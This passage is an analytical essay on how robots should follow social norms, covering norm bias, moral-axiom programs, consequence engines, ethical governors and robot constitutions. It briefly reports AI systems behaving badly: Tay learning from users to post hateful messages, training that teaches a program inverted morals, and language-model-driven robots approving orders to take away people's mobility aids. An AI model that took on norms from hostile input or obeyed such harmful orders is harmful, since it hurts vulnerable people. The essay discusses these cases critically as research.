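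Their categories also show how hard it is to separate safety from social norms in a robot's code. Rezaei and colleagues treat safety as one kind of social norm, and they include psychological stress in it as well as injury. Engineers define tolerable risk by the current values of society. When the delivery robot leaves a metre and a half between itself and a patient on crutches, an engineer may record this as a safety distance, while the patient thinks of it as good manners. The label usually makes no difference, but it does if the code ranks safety above every other norm, because staff could then shorten a polite distance in a crowded corridor but not a safety distance.

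## The objection that social norms can be wrong

Designers who build a robot to do whatever people expect will sometimes build in expectations that people should not have. Few would object to a hospital delivery robot that keeps a polite distance from patients, as people on the ward expect. But until the 1960s, many American hospitals put black and white patients on separate wards, and a robot that learned the norms of one of these hospitals would have learned to segregate patients too.

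The objection is that a robot can conform perfectly to a social norm and still act wrongly. A norm depends on what the members of a group do and what they expect of each other, and groups can expect unjust things. Conformity to a norm is therefore not what makes a robot's conduct right.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) invites this objection by arguing that robots entering human societies must conform to their norms because no human community can exist without norms. The premise is plausible, but it only shows that a community needs some norms. For example, a hospital can run well without segregation, even though it would struggle if nobody agreed who leaves the lift first.

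### Which claim the objection defeats

The objection defeats the substantive claim that right conduct is nothing more than safety and conformity to norms. If that were true, a robot porter that followed the norms of a segregated hospital would have behaved well as long as it put nobody at intolerable risk. The wards for black patients were often worse, but a defender of the claim could not call them unsafe, because that society tolerated them, which made them safe enough by the engineers' definition. Segregation would also have been unjust even if the wards had been equally good.

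A relativist could instead defend the claim by saying that right conduct in a society is whatever that society accepts. On this view, the people who campaigned against segregation were wrong until they had persuaded enough others, even though what they said did not change. Some philosophers accept this result, but it would give a hospital little moral reason to drop a norm before most people had turned against it.

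The definitional claim holds because a bad code is still a code. The practical claim also holds because the people who write the code can leave out bad norms, although recognising them is harder than it sounds.

### Seven troubles with norms

In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, the Delft philosophers Coggins and Steinert (2023) collected reasons why a robot that follows norms may behave badly. Their best example is a receptionist robot. A western European company asks people in the service industry, most of them Christian or not religious, which norms a receptionist should follow. They mention that visitors normally take off sunglasses and scarves that cover their faces. The robot therefore asks every visitor to do this, including Muslim women who cover themselves for religious reasons. Coggins and Steinert call this a *norm bias*. (They write about the hijab, which normally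 leaves the face visible, so the example works better with a face veil.) Nobody meant to insult anyone, and the people consulted may have thought of the rule as ordinary politeness rather than one group's custom.

The second problem is *paternalism*, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Consulting better experts would not remove it. A robot standing in for a nurse might order patients to lose weight without asking whether they want advice. Coggins and Steinert also describe a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. This example is less convincing because a hospital could have such a rule for the sake of the other patients in the room.

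If users voted on the norms instead of leaving them to experts, 51 per cent could impose a norm on the other 49, which is the *tyranny of the majority*. The company could require a much larger majority, as Vanderelst and Willems did with their 75 per cent threshold, but widely shared norms can be bad too. For example, most white Americans once supported segregation. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called opinions that people hold only because nobody questions them "dead dogma". Coggins and Steinert suspect that the handshake is an example, since it spreads germs and makes people touch strangers.

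Votes can also be misleading. In *pluralistic ignorance*, many members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because they think everyone else approves. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many American students disliked heavy drinking but believed they were unusual. In the 1970s Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation. Suppose the nurses on a ward skip their breaks because each thinks the others would disapprove of taking one. A robot that learns by watching them will bring them work at break time, giving each nurse another reason to think that good nurses don't take breaks.

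People may agree that a norm is bad and still follow it out of habit. Coggins and Steinert borrow the sociologist Allan Johnson's term for this, *paths of least resistance*. A company's staff may sincerely believe in equality, yet recommend a male voice for the robot that gives instructions and a female voice for the one that looks after people. If the designers give the robot that gives instructions a female voice, some of the same staff may find it irritating without realising why.

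Norms also become outdated, sometimes very quickly. A robot that greeted visitors with a handshake would have seemed friendly in January 2020, but by March it would have been a health hazard. Designers could have the robot update its norms from what people do, but it would then have to distinguish people who are breaking a rule from people who are starting a new one. The first office workers to wear jeans looked badly dressed, and it became clear only later that they were starting a new norm. The robot will keep old norms going if it updates too slowly and copy bad behaviour if it updates too fast.

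Finally, robots can change norms. A robot with a nurse's bedside manner cannot do everything a nurse does, so patients have to learn not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses have to keep reminding those who forget. Patients and nurses may both like the new routines less. People who talk to virtual assistants also get used to giving blunt orders. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of users said they were rude to these assistants, and some researchers report that the habit carries over into conversations with people.

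These troubles do not all support the same conclusion. The receptionist and the segregated hospital show that following norms can mean treating people badly, but the worry about changing norms depends on the assumption that many existing norms are worth keeping. Coggins and Steinert accept this. They want designers to examine norms more critically, not to stop building robots that follow them.

### What a robot adds to a bad norm

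Most of these worries first arose about people, and a human receptionist might make the same request to a veiled visitor. But another might feel embarrassed and wave the visitor through, and a third might fetch a colleague. If a manufacturer installs the same robot in two hundred buildings, the robot will make the same request in all of them. The manufacturer can correct every robot with one update, but only after somebody has complained to the right person.

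A robot can also keep a norm going when people would otherwise drop it, because it follows the rule whatever they do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that one such individual can change what a whole group does. Suppose a hospital has ten receptionists who ask visitors to uncover their faces. The first will stop asking whatever the others do, the second will stop once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. Eventually all ten stop. If a robot that always asks replaces the second receptionist, the first still stops, but the third sees only one colleague stop and keeps asking. The robot and the other eight receptionists therefore go on asking indefinitely.

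If the hospital instead programs the robot never to ask, the third receptionist sees two colleagues who don't ask, and the norm collapses as before. Real people do not have such precise thresholds, and they may not count a robot as a colleague.

A robot that remembers its conversations may pick up bad norms from its users and keep them. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) studies this problem in language models, using stories such as one about an older worker who fails at a task because he is "stuck in old ways".

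Some experimental evidence suggests that robots can shift people's moral judgements. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) examines a flaw in how robots handle unclear orders. When someone says "knock over the computer" and there are two computers, the robot asks which one before its software has checked whether the order is acceptable. The robot may later refuse, but its question has already made it sound willing to comply.

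In one experiment, 58 Americans watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about as tall as a child, in a laboratory. Half saw a man ask Pepper to inspect a computer, and half saw him ask it to knock one over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether he meant the left one or the right one. Before and after watching, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating started low, around 2. It rose more among those who had seen the request to knock one over, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The data were about 310 times more likely if the two groups really differed than if they didn't.

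But the experiment does not show that Pepper's question caused the change. Only one group heard a man casually order a robot to damage laboratory equipment, and this alone may have suggested that the computer didn't matter much. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and that they measured only what people said immediately afterwards. So their experiment is reasonable evidence that an exchange with a robot can change how people judge an act in one situation, but little evidence that the change lasts. Williams et al. add in *Voice in the Machine* that talking robots, like smart speakers, can perpetuate the norms of dominant groups, and that combining speech with a body brings new risks.

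### Ethical by luck

Pepper's designers could fix its question by checking the order first. A robot that learns all its norms from other people has a more basic problem. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and withdrew it the same day because users had taught it to post hateful messages. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) argues that such a system can be ethical only by luck. If Tay's users had been nicer, it would have posted nicer messages, but it would still only have been repeating what people wrote to it.

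A robot that classifies hitting as wrong only because its training data did so would classify it as right if the data were reversed. Philosophers call being right in this way epistemic luck. Similarly, someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief but does not know what time it is. Machines are also easier to corrupt than people, since exposing a person to a million bad examples would take years.

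Olson argues that children depend less on luck, even though they learn their morals from whoever raises them. The argument draws on research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others, who argued that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Children usually say it would be all right to call the teacher by her first name if she allowed it, but not to hit another child, even with her permission.

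Olson wants robots to pass the same test. They would still need to study what people around them think, which Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* calls descriptive ethics. But they would also have a few moral principles that no training data could change. A hospital robot could learn from its surroundings that visitors leave umbrellas at the door. If visitors told it that some patients deserve contempt, it would record this as the visitors' belief and would not act on it.

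Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a program of this kind. Its five principles forbade harming others, acting unfairly, restricting freedom and blocking access to resources, and required helping others. They took 109 descriptions of rule-breaking from psychological studies, 34 moral and 75 conventional, and reversed the usual judgment of each. In this "Inverted World", everyone agrees that one should hit people and eat with one's fingers. They then trained one version of the program with the principles and one without.

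| | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Inverted conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The zero was inevitable, because that version had no information except the reversed judgements. The principles hardly interfered with learning conventions, which is the more useful result. The program rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm.

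The program also got all 27 prohibitions right but only one of the seven duties to help, because the logic treats the two differently. If harming is forbidden and kicking a dog is a way of harming, then kicking a dog is forbidden. But if helping is required and sharing lunch is a way of helping, it does not follow that sharing lunch is required, since one could help in some other way. So when everyone in the Inverted World condemned helping, the program usually had no basis for rejecting their view. A hospital robot built this way might resist learning to hurt patients but still learn to ignore them.

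The test also somewhat favoured the program. Where the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to fit their five principles. The program could also recognise something as harmful or unfair only if its database classed it that way. It would accept serving private patients first as a harmless local custom unless somebody had entered that practice as an example of unfairness.

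Fixed values can have drawbacks in other systems too. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) found that moral training made language models more resistant to hostile instructions but lowered one model's accuracy on an ethics test.

### Norms that nobody chose

Developers increasingly use large language models to decide what robots do. These models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a hospital that buys a robot controlled by one may also get norms and stereotypes that nobody there chose.

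Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B decisions a robot might make about a person, such as how close to stand, how much to trust them, and what facial expression to show. They changed only the description of the person, for example their nationality, religion or disability, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. Both models treated some groups worse than others, though not the same groups. GPT-3.5 also tended to ask women rather than men to do the laundry, and almost always asked non-disabled people to cook, even when the disability would not prevent someone from cooking.

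The majority's manners are a poor guide, as one result from Hundt and colleagues shows. GPT-3.5 chose a sad or pitying face for a robot meeting a blind person. Hundt and colleagues cite research in which disabled people describe such pity as harmful, though many sighted people would consider it kind and it may well be the norm in some places. A robot that learned from what most people do would not discover this harm, because most people are not the ones being pitied.

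The researchers also gave language models harmful instructions to evaluate. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), the models overwhelmingly approved an order to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user, and every model failed the safety tests. Accepting one harmful instruction was enough to fail, a strict standard that Hundt and colleagues defend by comparing robots to new aircraft, which engineers ground after a single critical failure. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. The researchers also deliberately put personal details into the instructions, even when those details were irrelevant to the task.

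A robot can't discriminate by religion if it has no information about anyone's religion. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a simulated office. A robot had to take a confidential document about leave to one of two equally distant personnel officers, Tom and Mary. Its instructions described Tom as 25 and Asian, and Mary as 55 and American. The researchers ran the task 100 times with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1), which consistently gave the work to Mary. They suspect that the models assumed she was more experienced.

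Liu and colleagues then added a filter that randomly altered the personal details before the model received them. If such a filter swaps the two descriptions one time in four, a model that always picks the person described as 55 will pick Mary three times in four. If it swaps them half the time, Mary and Tom will get equal work. The researchers proved that more randomness lowers the maximum possible inequality, and the models did share the work more evenly as the randomness increased. But the researchers warn that the method can make decisions worse when personal details matter. They often matter in medicine, where a robot that does not know a patient's age may bring her the wrong dose.

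### Choosing which norms to keep

The law can filter out many of the wrong norms. A hospital can remove any norm that would make its robot discriminate illegally, without first deciding what makes discrimination wrong. Lawyers still have to interpret words like "fair". *Exploring fairness in service robotics* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) develops a working definition of fairness for service robots from legal, social and technical considerations.

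However, the law may support the questionable norm. Laws required segregation in much of the American South. In the Netherlands, a law has banned face coverings in hospitals since 2019, so a legal filter would not stop a receptionist robot there from asking a woman to remove her veil. An appeal to human rights might not settle the matter either. The European Court of Human Rights upheld France's wider ban in 2014, while the United Nations Human Rights Committee found in 2018 that it violated the religious freedom of two women.

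The people affected could choose the norms instead, and Coggins and Steinert recommend including marginalised groups. Robot designers still need to do more to include them. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on the values at stake when robots work in healthcare, education and homes, and found that the publications' authors all worked in North America or Western Europe. They then asked experts in the ethics of technology to check and revise the resulting list of values. This is a sensible way to compile a list, but a patient might have added a value that neither the publications nor the experts mentioned.

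Asking people directly can also reveal pluralistic ignorance, if the questions separate what people think from what they believe others think. The nurses who skip their breaks could say anonymously whether they approve of the norm and how many of their colleagues they think approve. If 20 per cent approve but most guess that 80 per cent do, the robot should not learn the norm, and the nurses would probably like to see the results. Such a survey would not protect a minority from a majority that sincerely wants something unfair. The company with the receptionist robot could give veiled women a veto over rules about veils, but it would first have to decide that their objection should count for more than other people's preferences.

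Regular revision helps with outdated norms, provided that people make the changes. Tay went wrong because it updated itself continuously. A hospital could review its robot's code twice a year and give someone the authority to change it immediately in an emergency, such as a pandemic.

It could also give the robot a narrower job. Hundt and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a language model is safe for robots in general, it may be better to test robots for particular settings. A robot that carries linen between two rooms encounters few norms, so a committee can check them all quickly. But norms can be harmful even in a narrow setting, as with the receptionist robot, which never leaves the lobby but still insults some visitors.

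### Whether the choice needs a moral theory

Each of these remedies requires a moral judgement. The hospital has to decide which rights outrank custom, whose objections count most, and whether a change would be an improvement. A critic can therefore say that the designers still rely on moral theory, with the committee applying it instead of the robot.

Olson raises a similar problem for fixed principles. The robot would have to accept them "because God says we should", where God is whoever wrote the program. The robot would then still depend on luck, this time in having good programmers rather than good company. Olson replies that the principles should be abstract enough to depend less on any one society. This helps only up to a point, because somebody has to decide what a principle covers, and more abstract principles leave more to decide. For example, people who all agree to forbid unfairness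 can still disagree about whether private patients may go first.

The best answer to the critic is that people can make moral judgements without a general theory of what makes actions right. They can see, for example, that a shopkeeper who overcharges blind customers is cheating them. Different theories may also support the same judgement, as in an overlapping consensus. Olson thinks that a robot needs some prescriptive basis but does not argue for a particular theory, and the program Olson built with Forbus worked with five short principles. Abbo and colleagues likewise adopt a definition of value that follows no "universal maxim". Although they say it is closer to contractualism, which is a moral theory, someone who rejects contractualism could still use their list.

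The critic can reply that judgements made without a theory may just be more norms. A committee of respectable men in the nineteenth century would have confidently judged that women should not vote. Turiel's question would not have exposed the mistake, because many of them would have said that women's suffrage was wrong even in a country that allowed it. The question shows which rules people regard as moral, but people can be wrong about those rules too.

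This is a serious difficulty, but a complete moral theory would not have removed it. Immanuel Kant had one of the most carefully developed moral theories, and he classed women as passive citizens without a vote. James Mill argued in 1820 that women could be left out because their fathers and husbands would look after their interests. His son John Stuart Mill argued for women's suffrage in Parliament in 1867. Both were utilitarians, but they disagreed about whether men could be trusted to represent women, which women themselves were in a better position to know.

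The critic is right that a robot's code depends on moral judgement, but people can write one without waiting for a settled moral theory. They need to consult those who object to its rules, as well as safety engineers and local custom, and be able to change those rules.

Sometimes they will listen carefully and still disagree, as the courts and committees did about veils. It then makes sense to separate the norms the robot follows from those it enforces on others. A receptionist robot can greet everyone politely and leave any question about a visitor's face to a human colleague, who could take her to a private room and ask a woman to check her identity. Leaving the rule out is also a moral choice, as people who think everyone should uncover their face at the door will object, but a mistake by the human colleague affects one visitor, who can argue with him.

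## How a written code is made to govern a robot

Most human receptionists would know how to follow a hospital rule such as "leave questions about a visitor's face to a human colleague." A receptionist robot would need some way to tell who is a visitor, who counts as a colleague, and what to do when nobody else is at the desk. Before 2025, roboticists mostly had to translate such rules into symbols or numbers, and they tested the results on small robots in laboratories. Developers can now give the rules in ordinary language to the AI model that controls a robot, which avoids the translation but makes it harder to be sure that the model will follow them.

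### Rules attached to roles

In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) organised a robot's norms into institutions, which they define as social situations with their own rules, such as a football match or a purchase. Programmers describe each institution with four lists: the roles people can play, the actions that matter, the objects involved, and the norms that connect them. In football, for example, a referee must not play, and a team can have only one goalkeeper, who must defend the goal and may handle the ball in the penalty area.

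A hospital could describe its deliveries in the same way. The robot would have the role of courier, which would require it to open the drug drawer for a nurse and forbid it from doing so for a visitor. This improves on Asimov's laws, under which the robot would obey either person.

Programmers connect these general rules to a particular robot, nurse or drawer in a second step called *grounding*, which links each role to somebody present, each action to something they can physically do, and each object to a real thing. Children ground the rules of football when they agree that two trees are the goalposts. Because the rules and the grounding are separate, the same rules can govern a team of children, a team of robots or a mixture.

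Software then checks whether the grounding is *admissible*, meaning that everyone can do what their role obliges them to do and each role has the right number of players. It also checks whether a course of events *adheres* to the institution, meaning that it breaks none of the norms. Mathematically, each norm stands for the set of all courses of events that satisfy it, so an adherent course of events belongs to all of these sets.

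Tomic and colleagues illustrate this with a small humanoid robot that buys a battery from a woman called Sally. The buyer must pay and then receive the goods, and the seller must take the payment and hand the goods over. In one story, the robot gives Sally cash and she gives it a battery. In the other, she gives it cash instead. Sally makes the right movements in both stories, taking something and then giving something, but the second story fails the check because only a battery counts as goods in this institution. The software can detect this without a theory of why cheating is wrong. It would also approve a sale in which Sally overcharged for a dead battery, because the norms don't cover the price or condition of the goods.

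The researchers also used the method to run a children's game on real robots. A runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each one, while a catcher chases the runner. One robot could drive to any letter and speak, so it could be the runner. The other could only follow somebody, which is enough for a catcher. When a child took over as runner, the programmers only had to reassign the roles, not change the rules of the game.

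The programmers had to supply the norms in advance, along with a precise meaning for each in terms of things the robot can detect, a list of what everybody present can do, and usually the grounding. Tomic and colleagues treat it as a separate problem for the robot to work out somebody's role from their behaviour, or to tell whether two people with a ball are playing football, basketball or tennis. This may be the hardest part on a ward, where the man in a jacket beside the bed could be the consultant or the patient's son. The robot can't apply the rule about the drawer until it knows which he is.

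### A robot that tries out its actions first

In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, Blum and Liu argued that people will trust robots only if the robots are "more than just safe". They gave their robot a *consequence engine*, which contains a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. The engine simulates each action the robot could take, predicts what would happen to the robot and any human nearby, and scores the results. The robot then compares the scores to choose an action. Winfield told Elektor Magazine that his group programmed only how the robot chooses among alternatives, not responses to thousands of situations.

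*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives a simple version of the scoring: 0 for anyone who stays safe, 4 for anyone in a collision and 10 for anyone who falls into a hole. The scores would apply, for example, when a person is walking towards a hole while the robot heads for a target on the other side.

| Robot's action | Score for the human | Score for the robot |
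|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the target | 10 | 0 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |
| Get in the person's way | 4 | 4 |

If every action were equally safe for the human, the robot would choose one that is safe for itself. Here they are not, so it ignores its own score and takes the action with the lowest human score, which is to get in the person's way, although it would normally avoid bumping into people. By the same rule, it would drive into the hole to spare somebody a gentle bump, because a human score of 0 is better than 4. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the rule cannot account for cases where a disaster for the robot might matter more than a small inconvenience for a person.

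The group tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots that researchers use for teaching and experiments. One e-puck had the consequence engine and a target to reach, and others stood in for humans and headed for a virtual hole. The stand-ins turned aside if something blocked their path, so the first robot could save them by driving in front of them. (The scoring on the real robots was more complicated than in the table: a weighted sum that also counted progress towards the target and distance from the "humans".)

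With one "human" on the field, the robot saved it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent, so in roughly two runs out of five both fell in. Sometimes the robot had no time to reach them, and noise and the exact starting conditions affected who moved first. But Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, also describes a run in which the robot dithered between the two and saved neither. The simple scoring may explain this. If the robot can stop only one of them, saving either gives the same total of 14 for the humans (4 for the collision and 10 for the fall). A robot that keeps recalculating therefore has little reason to stick with its first choice, and a slight change in anyone's position may make it switch. Programmers could add a rule that the robot must finish one rescue before considering another, but this would not settle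 whom to rescue first.

The perfect record with one "human" is also less impressive than it sounds, because the danger never varied and the stand-in moved predictably and always gave way to obstacles. A real pedestrian might step around the robot and fall in anyway.

The group later moved to humanoid robots. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments in which a robot with a similar "ethical layer" protected a second humanoid, again standing in for a person, from harm. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how this layer interrupted the robot's own plans when it predicted a violation of Asimov's laws, and concludes that the layer restricted the robot's actions more than it directed them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found that people could easily use the design of an ethical robot for harmful purposes.

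Programmers using this method have to supply a simulation, a score for each kind of outcome, and an order of priority between humans and robots. The simulation works best for dangers that follow from simple physics. A hospital could use it to keep a robot from blocking a fire door. The hospital could also use it to enforce a rule against waking patients, but only if somebody decided how bad it is to wake a patient, and whether waking three patients is worse than giving one antibiotic late.

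### A governor that software can check

A robot may behave badly in a situation that researchers did not think to test, however many trials they run. The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher therefore used *model checking*, in which one program checks every possible run of another for violations of a stated requirement. Model checking is practical only for fairly small programs, so it helps to put the ethical rules in a separate component, called a *governor*, that examines the robot's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had introduced the idea of an ethical governor some years earlier.

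Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine in this form. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which might lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The model checker covered every combination and proved that the engine never chose an action that would drop the human into the hole unless all the other actions would too.

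This result is much stronger than a few dozen trials could give, but it covers only the engine's choices, not what then happens to people. The researchers also simulated a robot and two people on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The checker proved that the robot always saved a person if it had identified them as in danger and could reach them safely. One of the two people still fell into the hole about 72 per cent of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its target, and by the time it could identify that person as in danger, the hole lay between them. The engine assessed one move at a time, so it could not account for the fact that a harmless first move might leave the robot in the wrong place for the second.

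Dennis, Fisher and others later built a governor for a robot that watches for people walking towards danger. A planner suggests several points where the robot could intercept the person, and the governor ranks these tasks by Asimov's laws. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* explains how they checked it. For each pair of tasks and each law, either task could be better, or they could be equal. With three tasks and three laws, there are nine such comparisons and up to 19,683 combinations of results. In all of them, if the governor chose a task that broke the Third Law, every alternative broke the First or Second.

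Dennis and Fisher point out that this proves only that the governor follows the code, not that the code is worth following. To test the code itself, they recommend scenarios where people already know the right answer. In earlier work, they ranked four duties for an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. It should avoid harming people above all, then animals, then itself, then property. They checked that it would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available. The ranking does not distinguish the road from a field with power lines, since landing on either threatens property, so a pilot who strongly prefers one would have to add a rule.

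Their best argument for such tests is a smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire. Its programmers had given it the *principle of double effect*, a moral theory from Catholic theology. Under this principle, an act with both good and bad effects can be permissible if the good outweighs the bad and the bad is not the means to the good. The programmers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people's safety.

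At night, the obvious plan was to turn on the lights and get everyone out, for a total of +9. The principle forbade this because people needed the lights to see their way to the door. The lights had a negative value, so the house would have been using something bad as a means to something good. The problem would not have arisen in daylight, when nobody would have needed the lights.

Each of those numbers looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. They therefore don't accept that a code is correct just because the people it affects have approved it. The researchers could not at first agree on a repair, but they now lean towards counting the use of electricity as a further result of the lights being on. The electricity use would then be a side effect of the escape instead of part of the means, and the principle would allow it.

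The story somewhat supports the view that robots can do without moral theory. The rule "If there is a fire, get everybody out" would have worked better than a doctrine that theologians and philosophers have refined for centuries. But a badly written code could fail in a similar way if it ranked saving electricity too high. The remedy in both cases is to check the system against a list of situations where everyone knows what should happen.

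The designer of such a governor has to supply a ranked code, a list of requirements to prove, and reliable predictions of what each action will do. The proof doesn't guarantee that the predictions are right. If the delivery robot's camera misidentifies a child as a laundry bag, the governor will apply the code correctly but treat the child as a laundry bag.

### Robot constitutions

Many newer robots use large AI models that process images and language, so they can read a code written in ordinary language. A *robot constitution* is a list of behavioural rules that developers give to such a model. The idea comes from chatbots, whose developers have language models criticise and revise their own answers using written principles. The first robot constitutions were written by hand, which limited how many unusual dangers they could cover.

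A constitution is mainly meant to provide *semantic safety*, which means avoiding harms that depend on what objects and situations mean. For example, a robot could harm a patient with a peanut allergy by serving them a biscuit that contains peanuts. A bumper that detects contact with the patient cannot prevent this, and neither can the speed limits and separation distances in engineering standards.

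For the Google DeepMind study *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues had AI models write the constitutions. The models used images of real places and hospital records of injuries to generate about 500,000 situations and three million instructions. This collection, called the ASIMOV Benchmark, includes many instructions that a robot should refuse. The models also wrote rules to prevent undesirable behaviour, which the researchers combined into constitutions of various lengths. A model then amended the rules by imagining cases where a rule would give a bad result and rewriting it to deal with them. Finally, people voted on whether actions were acceptable, and the researchers measured how often a model with each constitution agreed with them.

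The best constitution matched the human votes 84.3 per cent of the time. Sermanet and colleagues also found that automatic amendment could increase agreement. They declined to propose a single constitution for all robots. Their decision fits the argument that robots need codes for particular settings, since a robot in a butcher's shop needs different rules about knives from one in a nursery.

A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), draws its rules from science fiction. A language model recalled decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 films, novels, programmes and scientific books, suggested better and worse alternatives, and derived 13,426 distinct rules. Some of the rules reflect the stories they came from. One, based on the play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rise up against humans, forbids a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate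 self-defense". It would therefore allow a care robot to hit a confused patient who was trying to break it.

The researchers dealt with such rules partly by amending them and partly by choosing which to include. To assemble a constitution of 128 rules, they had a model consider candidates one at a time, and it accepted only about 6 per cent. It rejected 1,446 because they overlapped with rules already on the list and 579 because it flagged ethical problems in them. It compared rules only in pairs, so it could miss a conflict that arises only when three rules combine. The researchers say their constitutions are meant for research, not for robots that require safety guarantees.

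Developers who use a constitution have to specify less in advance than with the other methods. They don't need to list every object or score every outcome, because the model has already learned a good deal about peanuts and allergies. But nobody can use a model checker to verify everything a large AI model might do with an English sentence, and a hospital committee can read the whole constitution and still not know how the robot will apply it.

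### Asimov's First Law meets a surgeon

A robot surgeon whose patient has an appendix about to burst cannot obey Asimov's First Law, which forbids both injury and harmful inaction. Cutting the patient open would injure her, and doing nothing would allow her to come to harm. Switching the robot off would not avoid the moral question, because a decision not to act also has a moral side, as *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) observes.

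An amending model could notice this case and add an exception:

*A robot may injure a human being only if doing so minimises harm overall.*

The surgeon may now operate. The next step is to look for a case in which the new version goes wrong, and moral philosophy has a famous one. Five patients will die without transplants, and a healthy man in the waiting room has all the organs they need. One death is less harm than five, so the amended law tells the robot to kill him. The model therefore tries again:

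*A robot may injure a human being only to treat that person, with their consent, and if the expected benefit to them outweighs the injury.*

This protects the man in the waiting room, but it also stops the robot from operating on an unconscious woman after a car crash, because she cannot consent. A third amendment could allow emergency treatment for patients who cannot consent and have not refused it beforehand.

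The amended rule is much longer than Asimov's and much better. It also looks rather like hospitals' existing rules on consent, so a committee could have saved time by starting with those. Amendment will probably be more useful where nobody has written the rules yet, such as whether a robot should hand a walking stick to a patient whose physiotherapist has told her to practise without it. The main weakness of amendment is that the model only fixes the failures it identifies. Without the transplant case, the first amendment would have looked fine.

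### Whether "minimise harm" is a moral theory in disguise

The first amendment would have led to an innocent man's death, although it sounds like common sense, because it added up the harm to everybody and allowed anything that reduced the total. Consequentialists judge actions in this way, although minimising harm is narrower than producing the most good because it ignores benefits other than preventing harm. A care robot that only minimised harm might discourage a patient from walking in the garden, because she could fall and her enjoyment would not count. Like consequentialism, however, the amendment rules out no act in itself, which is the feature deontologists object to most.

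The way a robot's program combines scores can also build in an ethical theory. The consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues rebuilt adds up the scores of all the humans involved. A collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, so three collisions total 12, and the robot would let one person fall in to spare three others a collision. Nobody argued for this conclusion, which follows from the seemingly minor programming decision to add up the scores.

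*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* classes Asimov's laws as a consequentialist framework. Winfield's robots can apply the law "a robot may not injure a human being" only by predicting what will happen to people and comparing the results, even though the law reads like a duty. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield says that a robot with consequentialist ethics seems possible to build, because software can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build one with an ethics of duty or virtue. If he is right, designers who ignore moral theory are likely to end up with a consequentialist robot rather than a neutral one, because that is the easiest kind to build.

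Winfield's point applies mainly to robots that choose actions by simulating them. A flat prohibition is easy to program if the robot can recognise the forbidden act, and Tomic's institutions contain many such prohibitions. A robot can follow the rule "Never open the drug drawer for a visitor" without predicting anything, and the rule holds even if opening the drawer would do some good.

A rule to minimise harm commits a robot to a moral theory if it is the highest rule in the code and covers everybody at once. A lower rule to minimise harm need not do this. If other rules already forbid acting without consent or sacrificing one person for another, a surgeon robot can minimise harm by choosing the smallest incision, and a strict Kantian would have no reason to object. A committee that wants to avoid taking sides between moral theories should look for any rule that lets the robot hurt one person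 to benefit others. It may keep such a rule, for example to let a robot push past a visitor to reach a patient in cardiac arrest, but it should recognise that this is a moral choice.

### What agreement with human votes is worth

The score measures how well a model predicts what people will approve of when they read about a situation. The researchers built the benchmark around dangerous and undesirable situations, whereas a delivery robot spends most of its day moving along corridors, so a score of 84.3 per cent does not mean that the robot behaves badly one time in six. The score is still useful, because a model that rates handing hot coffee to a toddler as acceptable should not control a robot.

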